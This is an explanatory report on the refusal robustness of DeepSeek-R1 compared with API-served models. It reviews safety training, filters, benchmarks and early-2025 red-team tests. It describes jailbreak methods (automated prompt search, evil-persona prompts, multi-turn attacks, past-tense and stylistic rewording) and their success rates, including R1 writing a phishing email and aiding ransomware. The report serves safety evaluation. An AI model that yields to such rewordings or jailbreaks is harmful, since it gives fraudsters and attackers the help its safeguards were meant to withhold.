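# Refusal Robustness of Open-Weight Reasoning Models Such as DeepSeek-R1 Compared with API-Served Models

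## What is being compared when an open-weight model is set against an API-served one?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and anyone can download and run it. Testers soon began checking how it handles requests it should refuse, such as those for malware or help with fraud. In an early test, the networking company Cisco reported that R1 complied with every harmful request, while some models available only through a company's servers refused most of them. Refusal robustness is how reliably a model keeps declining such requests, including when the user rewords or disguises them.

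A tester who sends prompts to a company's server is usually testing more than a model, so a result like Cisco's doesn't necessarily rank the models themselves. The same problem affects almost every number in this debate.

### Weights, reasoning and refusal

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the binary*, describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. R1 has 671 billion of them, of which about 37 billion are used to produce any one token (a word or a piece of a word). An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. The developer of an API-served model keeps them and lets people send requests to its servers through an application programming interface, or API. Many people call open-weight models "open source". Hall (2026), in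 *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls this term imprecise, since the developers don't usually release the training data or code.

R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the developer's own paper, describes the procedure. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition maths problem, and produces 16 attempts. A program scores each attempt, mainly on whether the final answer is right. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the chains of thought grow long. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1's thinking averaged 8,793 tokens, while the entire responses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 711.

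None of this teaches a model to refuse anything, so developers add safety training. They show the model examples of harmful requests paired with good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning in which a separate scoring model rewards safe answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Refusal is a tendency spread through the same weights the model uses to write poems and solve equations, not a stored list of forbidden topics, and a change of wording can shift it.

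Tendencies in a model's weights also remain when someone downloads it. *R1dacted* (2025) documents this for a different sort of refusal. R1 declines sensitive political questions about China both in DeepSeek's online chatbot and when someone runs the model privately, outside DeepSeek's control. So a downloaded model can refuse, but whether it refuses the things a safety tester cares about depends on what its developer trained into it.

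### One harmful request, followed through

Mazeika and colleagues separate model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, which add something around it. Suppose, for example, that someone wants an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords.

At an API service, the person first needs an account. The company can ask who they are, limit what new customers may do, and shut them out later. The request then reaches an input filter, typically a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its classifier for nuclear topics to an email spam filter. If the filter detects the fraud, the request may never reach the main model. Otherwise, the model receives the request, and its safety training may lead it to refuse.

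If the model complies anyway, an output filter can still check the answer before the customer sees it or while the customer is reading. Some filters score the text token by token and can stop it partway. Because an output filter checks the answer itself, it can catch harmful text even when the question looked innocent. Mazeika and colleagues note, however, that a jailbroken model can help a user get around the filter by encoding what it writes. The company also keeps a record of the exchange, so it can look for patterns across many conversations and close the account or retrain the filter. The safeguards plan that Anthropic published in 2025 includes real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and a rapid-response process. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence in depth and lists it as a strategy that developers are now adopting.

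Now the same person downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine or a rented one. There is no account with the developer and no filter, and the developer keeps no log. The request for the bank email goes straight to the model, the only one of the stages above that remains, and whatever the model writes appears on the screen.

The operator could install a filter, and a business that serves R1 to its customers has good reason to, but a fraudster does not. The fraudster can also try a request a thousand times unnoticed, and can retrain the model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections. Hall points out that a company with a proprietary model can modify its safeguards as new risks emerge, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it was. Misuse also becomes harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies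 AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarizes the 2026 edition of the international safety report.

A refusal from an API looks much the same whichever stage of the system produced it. Guo and colleagues note that their scores for other companies' models reflect both the model's training and the company's external controls. For R1, they could switch the controls off. An outside tester who compares self-hosted R1 with OpenAI's o1 is therefore comparing a model without external controls to one with them, and cannot tell from the scores alone how much of o1's advantage comes from the model itself.

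### The routes to DeepSeek-R1

Nor do "open-weight" and "served through an API" exclude each other. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes weights and also sells access to its models, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes. R1 was available both ways from its first day. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced a website, an API, downloadable weights under the permissive MIT licence, and six smaller "distilled" models. Other companies began hosting R1 within weeks. A person who said in 2025 that they had "used DeepSeek-R1" could have meant any of these:

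| Route | What produces the answer | Who can watch and block accounts | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Full R1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own |
| DeepSeek's API | Full R1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own, perhaps with different settings |
| Another company's hosting | Full R1 | The host | The host's, by default or as an option |
| Self-hosted full weights | Full R1 | Nobody outside | None, unless the operator adds one |
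| Self-hosted distilled model | A smaller Qwen or Llama model trained on R1's outputs | Nobody outside | None, unless the operator adds one |

DeepSeek runs a filter, which it calls a risk control system, around its "official DeepSeek services". That phrase doesn't make clear whether the app and the API are filtered in the same way.

Hosts of DeepSeek-R1 differ in whether they filter content by default. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* describes content filtering that is on by default, though customers can opt out. Amazon left filtering to the customer, and AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) "highly recommend[s]" adding its guardrails product. A test of R1 through Amazon may therefore have involved no filter at all, so readers learn very little from being told only that a test used an API. Filters also differ in what they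 look for. Microsoft names hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to hijack the model's instructions as risks for its default settings. Its named examples don't include cybercrime or chemical weapons, which feature heavily in safety tests.

Few individuals ran the full model at home. It needs at least 800 gigabytes of fast memory, according to an Amazon guide republished as HKU SPACE's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025), which uses a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a machine is within reach of a company, a university or anyone willing to rent one. On laptops, people ran distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. Guo and colleagues applied no reinforcement learning to them, so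 the distilled models never went through the stage in which R1 was rewarded for safe answers.

Local and online versions of R1 can behave quite differently. Fortune (2025) ran the eight-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro, and it answered a request for information about Xi Jinping that the online R1 had declined. One journalist's experiment can't establish whether the missing filter or the different weights caused the difference, but it does show why findings about "DeepSeek-R1" need to specify which version was tested.

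### How testers measure refusal

A refusal test needs a set of harmful prompts, a condition under which to ask them, a judge to read the answers, and a rate to report.

HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, is one of the standard prompt sets. It contains 510 "behaviours" that a publicly available model should not carry out, 400 of them text only and 110 involving images. The researchers wrote them by hand, starting from the usage policies of four AI companies. The behaviours fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. The mixture affects the scores. A quarter of the text behaviours are requests for copyrighted material, and when R1 did poorly on HarmBench in DeepSeek's own evaluation, Guo and colleagues attributed this to such questions, including requests for the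 lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Complying with these requests counts as a failure on the benchmark, but it is not the kind of failure that worries people about open weights.

The condition is the form of the request. A plain request asks directly. A reworded request asks for the same thing in another tense, style or framing, with no technical trick. A jailbreak adds text designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 methods on 33 models, including plain requests as a baseline and a range of jailbreaks. No method worked on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one.

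The judge is now usually another language model. HarmBench used a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, which was instructed to count an attack as successful even when the model's attempt at the harmful task was incompetent. Malware that doesn't run still counts, because the test measures the model's willingness rather than its skill. Judges vary in quality, and Guo and colleagues found the Llama judge unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o.

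For reasoning models, the comparison also depends on whether the chain of thought counts as part of the answer. Microsoft warns in its *DeepSeek-R1* model card that the reasoning may contain more harmful content than the final response. In DeepSeek's HarmBench run, R1 without a filter got a safety score of 58% with the chain of thought hidden and 35% with it visible.

The most common rate is the attack success rate. For a single behaviour y, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

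ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the prompts that try to elicit the behaviour, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to a prompt, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over a whole prompt set, this gives the share of harmful requests for which the tester obtained a compliant answer. DeepSeek reports an unsafe rate instead, the share of all responses that the judge labels harmful, and its judge has three labels to choose from: unsafe, safe and rejection. A safe response may engage with the question and warn the user. This is why a low unsafe rate need not mean many refusals. On DeepSeek's in-house set of 1,120 questions, asked plainly, R1 without a filter gave unsafe responses to 25.2% and refused only 5.6%. The remaining 69% or so were answers that the judge considered acceptable.

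A model's attack success rate can depend heavily on how the harmful requests are presented. Suppose a model is given 100 of them. When they are asked plainly, it complies with 5, for an attack success rate of 5%. When the same requests are put in the past tense, it complies with 40, and when a jailbreak is added to each, it complies with 90. The weights are the same in all three tests, so a report could truthfully give this model's attack success rate as 5% or 90%. If the 90% is compared with a rival's 5% on plain requests, the rival looks eighteen times safer, even if it would have done just as badly under the jailbreak.

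Repeated attempts can widen the gap between reported rates further. Suppose a fourth tester tries ten jailbreaks on each of 100 requests, and the judge labels 200 of the 1,000 responses harmful. The unsafe rate is 20%. If those 200 responses are spread over 90 of the requests, the attack success rate is 90%, because a request counts as a success for the attacker if any attempt works.

When Guo and colleagues added jailbreak text to their in-house questions, the unsafe rate of R1 without a filter rose from 25.2% to 85.9%.

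### What might explain the gap

If R1 still complies far more often than an API-served model when testers hold the condition, the judge and the rate fixed, there are four main possible explanations.

The gap between R1 and API-served models may exist because DeepSeek put less effort into safety training than its competitors. If so, open-weight models from other developers should differ considerably from one another when tested without filters. The gap may also exist because R1 was tested without a filter. In that case, adding one should close much of the gap, and API-served models should do worse whenever a tester can get past theirs. A third possibility is that reasoning training, which rewards a model over thousands of rounds for reaching an answer, might make it less likely to refuse. The same model should then refuse less often after this training than before it.

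The last possible explanation is that developers expect different kinds of misuse. A company that expects its typical misuser to be a curious customer typing into a chat window will prepare for different attacks than one that expects somebody with the weights, a rented server and plenty of time. This explanation overlaps with the others, since a developer who expects little misuse will probably also spend little on safety training and may see no need to recommend a filter.

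## What did the early-2025 tests of DeepSeek-R1 do and find?

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got harmful answers from R1 to all 50 of their requests. They published this result on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release, and 100% became the best-known figure about R1's safety. Other teams that tested R1 in the first months of 2025 reported 45%, 30% and, for questions in Chinese, 0%. These results are compatible because the teams made different requests and differed greatly in how hard they pushed the model to comply.

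### Fifty jailbroken requests

The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. In its post, Cisco says only that the algorithm goes beyond the team's earlier Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a program keeps searching for a wording that works. R1 was counted as failing on a request if it complied with any version of it.

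The team set every model's temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to 0. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which makes the results easier to reproduce. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

None of these results came from plain requests. Dyos (2025), writing for Fortune in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, called the prompts "trick questions". Cisco's own summary is easier to misread because it says R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" and doesn't give R1's compliance rate on plain requests. That rate could have been far lower. In the original HarmBench results from Mazeika and colleagues, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 3% of plain requests, 25% under Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and 58% under the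 strongest attack.

Fifty prompts is also a small sample, so while the test is strong evidence that this attack nearly always works on R1, it is weaker evidence that the attack never fails. If the attack's true success rate on R1 across all of HarmBench were p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 would be p⁵⁰. The usual 95% interval excludes values of p for which that chance is below 2.5%. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.929, so the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

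Cisco ran the same test on five other models and published the rates in a chart. The counts and intervals below are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Access | Attack success rate | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 100% | 50 | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open-weight | 96% | 48 | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | API-served | 86% | 43 | 73.3–94.2% |
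| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | API-served | 64% | 32 | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | API-served | 36% | 18 | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | API-served | 26% | 13 | 14.6–40.3% |

The press misreported some of these numbers. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* puts Claude at 36%. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, the source for Gemini's 64%, wrongly gives Claude the same figure as o1-preview. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributes the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. The 86% belongs to GPT-4o, the only model left on the list in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

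Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance". The contrast is stark with o1-preview and Claude, but smaller with Llama and GPT-4o. Llama resisted two prompts, a difference from R1 that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o resisted seven, which is harder to attribute to chance, though its interval still touches R1's. CX Today noted at the time that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

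The two open-weight models came last, but GPT-4o was only 10 points from Llama and 60 points from o1-preview, which the same company serves through the same kind of API. Even against o1-preview, 13 of the 50 prompts succeeded. Futurism quotes Alex Polyakov, who runs the security company Adversa AI, as drawing the general lesson that any model can be broken, though some take more effort than others.

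### What R1 did when asked plainly

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) measures how often R1 gives harmful answers to direct requests, which Cisco's post does not report. The team, based mainly at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, tested R1 on 200 HarmBench requests, leaving out the copyright category. R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of them, as judged by a classifier called Llama Guard.

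| HarmBench category | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 58.8% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 46.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Illegal activity | 12.1% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| General harm | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
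| **All 200, asked plainly** | 30.0% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| **All 200, with a jailbreak** | 72.5% | 66.0% | 76.0% | 73.0% |

R1 can refuse some harmful requests. It turned down a request for step-by-step help with deploying ransomware and warned about the legal consequences, and it gave a harmful answer to only one harassment request. The results in the second row are worrying. The percentages there work out to 13 harmful answers from R1 in 28 requests, compared with one from DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The exact rate is uncertain with so few requests, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

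All four models in the table are open-weight, so publishing the weights can't explain the differences between them. Google's Gemma 2, which is much smaller than R1, gave one harmful answer in 200. The researchers then had R1 write jailbreaks for the requests and tested them on all four models. Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 73%, slightly above R1's. Whatever made Gemma so much better at refusing plain requests gave it no advantage once the requests were disguised.

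The closest comparison with API-served models on plain requests comes from later in the year. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers R1-0528, the update that DeepSeek released in May, along with several OpenAI models. On 120 plain harmful prompts, the updated R1 gave harmful answers to 36 (30.0%) and OpenAI's o3 to seven (5.8%). On 96 jailbreak prompts, the rates were 39.6% and 0%. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller API-served model, gave harmful answers to 10.8% of the plain prompts and 18.8% of the jailbreak prompts. R1 therefore did worse than these OpenAI models even without jailbreaks. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly reports that R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini.

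### Questions about biological weapons

Anthropic ran a narrower test, asking models for information about biological weapons that isn't on Google or easy to find in textbooks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that R1 had done worse than basically any model Anthropic had ever tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He also said that current models were probably not "literally dangerous in this way", but that models might be within a year or so.

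Anthropic's written accounts are a little milder. In a submission to the White House science office that March, Anthropic (2025) reported that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made the malicious intent clear. Anthropic gave numbers in September, but only for the May update, R1-0528. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) told members of Congress on Anthropic's behalf that R1-0528 refused four of 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

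By Clark's figures, Claude refused about half of such requests, although the representative who raised the matter had said that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" them. R1-0528 did clearly worse, answering most of them. Refusal counts don't measure how useful the answers were. Clark wrote that Anthropic had found no capabilities in the R1 models that would create materially new national security risks.

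Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and both Amodei's interview and the March submission argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Chinese commentators objected, including one WeChat account, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, that warned of people who use AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". This suspicion is fair because Anthropic wrote the questions, ran the test and chose what to release. But the Montreal team had no such stake and also found R1 unusually willing to answer in this area. It gave harmful answers to nearly half of their requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs.

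### A 0% harm rate in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, tested the full R1 with CHiSafetyBench, a set of Chinese-language questions based on a government standard for generative AI services. R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions and had a harm rate of 0%, which looks like the opposite of Cisco's result.

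R1's 0% harm rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any model failed this test. The comparison included older and much smaller Chinese models, and all of them had harm rates below 2%. The definition of harm must also be narrow. Zhang and colleagues' examples of bad answers include a reply in which R1 offers ways to bring about age discrimination through culture, and this reply apparently did not count as harmful.

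The refusal rate is more informative. Qwen1.5-32B, an earlier open-weight model from Alibaba, refused 77.7% of the questions, ten points more than R1. R1's refusal rate also varied widely by category. It refused 94% of the questions under "violation of values", the best result of any model tested, but only 32% of those about discrimination. The benchmark's other categories are commercial violations, infringement of rights, and security requirements for specific services. Its sample questions cover topics such as a disputed reef in the South China Sea and extremist propaganda. Developers whose models must satisfy Chinese regulators have good reason to train for the "violation of values" category, and R1's scores suggest that DeepSeek did, but the scores are little help in predicting how R1 would respond to a request for malware.

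In a separate multiple-choice task, the models had to identify risky content. R1 scored 71.4%, compared with 84.2% for V3 and 91.1% for the best Qwen model. R1 refused more questions than V3, which refused 59.8%, but was worse at identifying risky content.

### The security companies

Most of the other early tests came from companies that sell protection against the problem they reported. Cisco recommends third-party guardrails in its post and mentions its AI Defense product. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products in the article by its research team, Unit 42. Enkrypt AI sells guardrails and monitoring.

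The findings of these tests vary a good deal in quality. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* covers a distilled model rather than R1 itself. The researchers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" web-hosted versions would respond differently. That is a large assumption, because DeepSeek filters its own services and distilled models have different weights from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), by contrast, evaluates each of the six distilled models in its own right.

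Unit 42 tested three multi-turn jailbreaks, which approach the harmful request over several messages, in seven scenarios that included phishing, malware and incendiary devices. All three techniques worked. The researchers reported "significant bypass rates" but gave no figures, so their result can't be compared with Cisco's. When asked directly for a phishing email in a bank's name, the model refused. After a jailbreak, it wrote one and added advice on tailoring the message to the victim. Much of the first output was vague, and the researchers needed follow-up prompts to get details.

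Fortune (2025) reports a similar result from the security firm KELA. Its researchers used a jailbreak that tells the model to adopt an evil persona, and R1 helped them develop ransomware. R1 had refused the same kind of task when the Montreal team asked directly.

For its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), Enkrypt AI placed harmful goals inside stories and, in a more advanced version, adjusted the prompt according to the model's replies. It succeeded against R1 in 45% of its tests for harmful content, and reported that R1 was 11 times as vulnerable as o1, six times as vulnerable as Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Those ratios imply rates of about 4% for o1 and 18% for GPT-4o. For what the company calls CBRN content (normally short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), R1's rate was 13%. The report gives no sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether o1's 4% is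 based on 20 failures or on one.

The examples are a bigger worry than the missing sample size. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) said that R1 had drafted "a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations". The answer in the full report is an essay about how extremists recruit, presented in its title as a way to help counter them. The CBRN example explains how mustard gas damages DNA, which is standard biochemistry and would not meet Anthropic's test of information that is hard to find in textbooks. The insecure-code example is a routine for keeping a program in memory under DOS, an operating system few people have used since the 1990s. Enkrypt presumably picked striking examples. If these are typical of what the judge marked as harmful, 45% is too high.

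AppSOC, another security company, reported that R1 failed 91% of its jailbreaking tests and 93% of its malware tests, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*.

Commercial interest clearly affected how these figures were presented, as the press release shows, but the figures are consistent with those from people who had nothing to sell. The Montreal team's 72.5% under jailbreaks lies between Enkrypt AI's figure and AppSOC's. DeepSeek, which had good reason to want a low number, measured an unsafe rate of 85.9% under jailbreaks when it tested R1 without a filter.

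### Why the figures differ so much

Most of the spread in the reported rates comes from whether a test used a jailbreak. When Marjanović and colleagues added a jailbreak but kept the model, requests and judge the same, R1's rate of harmful responses rose from 30% to 72.5%. DeepSeek's own evaluation showed an even larger increase.

Jailbreaks also differ in strength. *FlagEval Findings Report* used a fixed list of 96 jailbreak prompts and reports a rate of only 39.6% for the updated R1. Cisco's algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each request and needed only one to work. A model can do quite well against a fixed list and still fail against a search. DeepSeek's changes to the model in May could explain part of the difference between 39.6% and Cisco's 100%, but R1's rate on plain requests doesn't suggest a large improvement.

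The tests also covered different subjects. Among plain requests, R1's rate in the Montreal test ranged from about 5% for harassment to 59% for misinformation, so a tester could produce almost any figure in that range by changing the mix of topics. Anthropic asked only about biological weapons, one of R1's weak areas. CHiSafetyBench gives more weight to topics on which a Chinese developer has to be careful. The judges also differed, from Llama Guard to Cisco's combination of software and people, and nobody used one team's judge on another team's answers.

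For plain requests in English, the results agree more closely than the headlines suggest. R1 gave harmful answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's in-house questions and 30.0% of 200 HarmBench prompts, and its May update did so for 30.0% of 120 prompts. The agreement is partly luck, because the tests used different prompts and judges. Without a filter, R1 gives harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of plain requests, far from all of them. When a determined attacker uses a jailbreak, it complies with more or less everything.

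### Did cheap training compromise R1's safety?

Cisco also suggested that the methods that made R1 cheap to train, including distillation, reinforcement learning and having the model check its own chain of thought, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its experiment provides no evidence for or against this, because it measured only how six finished models behaved. The models came from five companies and differed in size, training data, safety training and external filters as well as in cost, so a single attack success rate for each can't show which of these differences mattered.

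The chart gives some reason to doubt that explanation. The most resistant model, o1-preview, is also a reasoning model, so learning to reason through a chain of thought doesn't necessarily ruin a model's refusals. The attack worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, which isn't a reasoning model and was made by Meta, a company with plenty of money. Distillation can't have weakened R1 itself, though it could have weakened the smaller models that DeepSeek made from R1.

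Even the premise about cost is open to dispute. Cisco contrasted R1's reported training cost of about $6 million with the "billions" spent by companies like OpenAI. Amodei rejected that comparison in the ChinaTalk interview, arguing that R1 roughly fit a trend of costs falling about fourfold a year. He is a competitor, though one who readily criticised the model in other respects.

Marjanović and colleagues call R1's results "unsurprising" because the model had not been through extensive safety training. "Compromised" instead implies that R1 had working safety mechanisms that something then damaged. If Marjanović and colleagues are right, DeepSeek could have kept all its cheap methods and still produced a model that refused more by putting more effort into teaching refusal. DeepSeek also seems to think the problem is fixable. Responding to a separate jailbreak report published by the vulnerability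 coordinator CERT/CC, the company called the jailbreak "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural flaw and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

Testing Cisco's idea would require running the same attack on one model before and after changing one part of its training. The closest comparison in these early results is between R1 and V3, and it is inconclusive because R1 gave more harmful answers than V3 in English but refused more questions than V3 in Chinese.

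## Does a model that refuses a plain request also refuse a reworded one?

Early tests of R1 mostly used plain requests or jailbreaks. Someone who gets a refusal can also reword the request, for example in slang, in technical language or as a question about history. This takes no skill, and some people will phrase a harmful request that way without trying to avoid a refusal.

Rewording can also change how R1 compares with API-served models. If the API-served models still refuse reworded requests and R1 doesn't, the gap is wider than tests with plain requests show. If all of the models comply with reworded requests, some of the API-served models' advantage exists only for the phrasings their developers expected.

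### 1,260 reworded requests

The closest test of rewording on R1 is *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, by researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville. In January 2025 they gave the same 1,260 harmful prompts to the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and a pre-release version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They ran the distilled model on their own server and used o3-mini through OpenAI's API.

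ASTRAL, a program the team had built earlier, used a language model to write the prompts. It combined 14 categories of harm with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, and wrote three prompts for each combination, for a total of 1,260. The styles were slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions. The persuasion techniques included citing an expert, citing an authority and stating something false. ASTRAL could also look up the news, so many prompts refer to the American election of November 2024.

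GPT-3.5 classified the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had marked as unsafe or couldn't classify. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). They didn't check the answers GPT-3.5 had marked as safe, so both counts may be too low. Many of o3-mini's unsafe answers were borderline, while most of R1's were clearly unsafe and often more detailed.

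The answers labelled "unsafe" vary widely. One published example, answering a badly misspelt question about how Meta has illegally tracked children's data, reads like a newspaper summary of the accusations against the company. Another sets out a plan for spreading false statistics about an election ruling.

The 12% rate is surprisingly far below the 25% to 30% that other testers measured for R1 on plain requests. The model, the prompts and the judge were all different, so the gap doesn't show that rewording made R1 safer. ASTRAL also didn't include a plain version of each prompt, so its results can be used to compare one style with another, but not to measure how much difference the rewording made.

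Those differences were large for R1, which gave 151 unsafe answers across six styles of 210 prompts each. It answered unsafely on 12 of the 420 prompts written in slang or uncommon dialects (2.9%) and on 139 of the 840 prompts in the other four styles (16.5%). Of those four, technical terms and role-play produced the most unsafe answers, followed by questions and misspellings. o3-mini gave too few unsafe answers to compare styles meaningfully.

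The choice among the five persuasion techniques made almost no difference to either model. This shows that the techniques had about the same effect, but not whether persuasion works, because every prompt used one of them.

### The 565 prompts that o3-mini may never have seen

OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%) with a message about a policy violation. The researchers counted these rejections as safe and suspected that a safeguard had stopped the prompts before they reached o3-mini. They point out that they were testing OpenAI's whole system rather than o3-mini alone.

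That leaves 695 prompts that o3-mini answered or refused itself. It gave unsafe answers to 15 of them, which is 2.2%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done with the other 565. If it would have given unsafe answers to u of those, its overall rate without the block would have been

(15 + u) / 1,260

The unsafe rate for o3-mini is 1.2% if u = 0 and 46.0% if u = 565. R1's 12.0% lies between these, so the test doesn't prove that o3-mini on its own was safer than the distilled R1.

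R1 was probably still less safe than o3-mini. To match R1's total of 151 unsafe answers, o3-mini would have needed 136 more from the blocked prompts. That is a rate of 24%, about eleven times its rate on the 695 prompts that got through. The blocked prompts were presumably more blatant, so a model with decent safety training should refuse them more easily. A fairer comparison would count R1's unsafe answers only on the same 695 prompts.

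The team had already run these 1,260 prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at a time when OpenAI's API did not reject prompts in this way. Before any human check, GPT-3.5 marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe. The matching figure for R1 is 161. R1 therefore gave two to three times as many unsafe answers as these two models, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one with o3-mini. It is unclear from these figures whether OpenAI trained o3-mini to refuse better than its older models or whether the block accounts for most of the difference.

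### Asking in the past tense

A cleaner way to measure the effect of rewording is to make each request twice, once plainly and once reworded. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) did this with 100 harmful requests. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each request into a question about how people did such things in the past, and GPT-4 to judge the answers.

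GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the same requests reworded once in the past tense. When each request was reworded 20 times, GPT-4o complied with at least one version for 88% of the requests.

The 57% is the success rate for a single question in the past tense, a mild rewording that a student of history might type. The 88% is the rate when a program rewrites a request up to 20 times until one version works, which is a deliberate attack, though an easy one. Most of the attack's success against GPT-4o was therefore possible with the mild rewording alone.

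Twelve of the 100 requests still failed on all 20 tries. If every request had a 57% chance of succeeding on each try, independently of the other tries, the chance of one failing all 20 would be 0.43²⁰, or about one in 20 million. For most models, putting requests in the past tense worked almost every time on hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that requests in the last three categories contain telltale words that are hard to remove by changing the tense.

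The rates below are GPT-4's judgements, with 20 tries for each of the two reworded columns.

| Model | Access | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | Open-weight | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | API-served | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | API-served | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | Open-weight | 0% | 74% | 59% |
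| o1-preview (OpenAI) | API-served | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | Open-weight | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | API-served | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | API-served | 1% | 88% | 61% |

On direct requests, these eight models look nearly the same. When the requests are reworded in the past tense, their rates range from 27% to 88%, and the API-served models do no better as a group than the open-weight ones. Llama 3 did best, with the help of a system prompt telling it to be safe, while the other models ran with default settings.

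The measured rates depend considerably on the judge. When Llama 3 70B judged the same experiment, with instructions to count an answer as unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details, GPT-4o's rate for past-tense requests was 65% and Claude's was 25%. Both are still far above the rates for direct requests.

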